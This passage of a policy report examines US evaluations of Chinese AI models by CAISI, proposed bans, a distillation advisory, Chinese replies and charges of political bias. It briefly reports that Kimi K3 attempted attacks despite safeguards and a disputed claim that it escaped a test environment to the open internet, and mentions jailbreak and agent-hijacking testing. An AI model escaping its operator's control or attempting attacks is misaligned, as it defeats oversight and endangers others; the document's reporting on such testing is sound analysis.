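Unlike Cotton, the committees used the government's test results, relying on NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. They also wrote that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. NIST's estimate that the model lagged by four months supports them, but Epoch AI's longer estimate doesn't. They also relied partly on Anthropic's comparison of the model with Mythos Preview, which newer American models had overtaken.

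The proposed bans would apply based on where a model comes from, regardless of its test results, so GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking would make no difference. The committees' reason is that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. But if evaluations can't be trusted to clear a model, CAISI's main role in procurement would be to supply evidence for a ban rather than to decide which models are safe enough to buy. Officials would also need a definition of a Chinese model that settles cases like Cursor's.

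The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants testing to play a larger role, with the Commerce Department publishing a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The assessments would cover jailbreaks, agent hijacking and other weaknesses, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translated summary republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu. CAISI would be the obvious unit to do this, but its fastest published assessments took about a week. It finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later. Three days would probably be enough for a few automated benchmarks, but not for a long search for new hijacking attacks.

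### The advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". Distillation is common in the industry, but Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the agencies were specifically accusing Chinese firms of using unauthorised access to obtain restricted capabilities. She said the allegations were still contested.

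CAISI was not among the agencies that issued the advisory, and The Korea Times doesn't connect the two. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs. That kind of evidence comes from account records and network traffic. CAISI's benchmark results can be consistent with distillation, as The Decoder argued about Kimi K3's weak hacking scores, but they can't prove it.

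The House investigation had started from similar worries. When the chairmen announced it in April, they wrote about unauthorised distillation by Chinese companies (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips that fall under American export controls. CAISI's assessments don't cover how a developer obtained its chips.

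In August the White House was also drafting plans to make other countries side with either the US or China on AI, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). No known source links those plans to CAISI's findings.

### Replies from China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear to have replied publicly to CAISI's results. Chinese officials have mostly responded to other American accusations. According to The Korea Times, Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation, asked Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations" and accused it of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". In 2025 the Chinese embassy defended China's AI governance system in response to the State and Commerce departments' memo on censorship, before CAISI had published anything on a Chinese model.

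Chinese commentary on American security reports is more general. The journal 文化纵横, which translated the CNAS study that Huxiu republished, argued that American hawks use various "security threats" to lobby the government to suppress China, and that the real worries are China's rising productivity and the loss of American market share. It also accused the United States of using its control over widely used software as a weapon, for example against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and told readers that the study did not represent objective facts. The journal was criticizing a think tank rather than CAISI, but the same argument could apply to Commerce Department evaluations.

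Eight days after the Kimi K3 assessment, the state-run China Daily published *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion piece by Evan Freidin. He contrasted China's openness with an American model "controlled by the elite" and argued that developers in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America can adapt Chinese models to their own languages without high costs. He conceded that openness has "risks of misuse", which is the main concern in the British and American hacking tests, so the disagreement is partly about how to weigh a risk that both sides accept.

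Chinese officials also treat American models as a security threat. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI can make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, according to The Korea Times. A similar concern led CAISI to test Chinese models for hacking ability.

### Accusations of politics

Some Western critics also doubt CAISI's impartiality. Eric Hartford called his essay on the first evaluation *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, and The Decoder, a German news site, suggested in May 2026 that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Winsome Marketing argued that CAISI's conclusions depended on its choice of benchmarks, weights and American comparison models. Every evaluation depends on such choices, so this is a reason to check them and not proof of bias. The technical objections to particular choices are stronger than the general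 accusation of bias.

In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for them. He also cited CAISI's finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and asked how the department would prevent similar models from causing cyber incidents.

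Khanna added that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet in August. That claim came from an outside researcher, not CAISI, and is hard to reconcile with Reuters' finding in September that no agent running on a Chinese model was known to have escaped its operator's control by itself. The researcher and Reuters may define an escape differently.

CAISI doesn't appear to have answered the charge of political bias directly. Its best defence is that some of its results don't suit the administration and that it committed to a benchmark suite in advance. Results from other testers also help. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks, which matches CAISI's overall hacking estimate. UK AISI is a close partner of CAISI and uses some of the same software, so the two are not fully independent, but it has less reason to flatter American companies.

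This defence covers only the results that CAISI published, not any it may have withheld. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain press reports that CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports" and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. His letter doesn't prove those reports. If they are correct, the public has seen only the assessments that officials allowed CAISI to publish. The likely direction of the bias would be unclear, because a strong result for a Chinese model could embarrass an administration that claims dominance but could also help it argue for tighter export controls.
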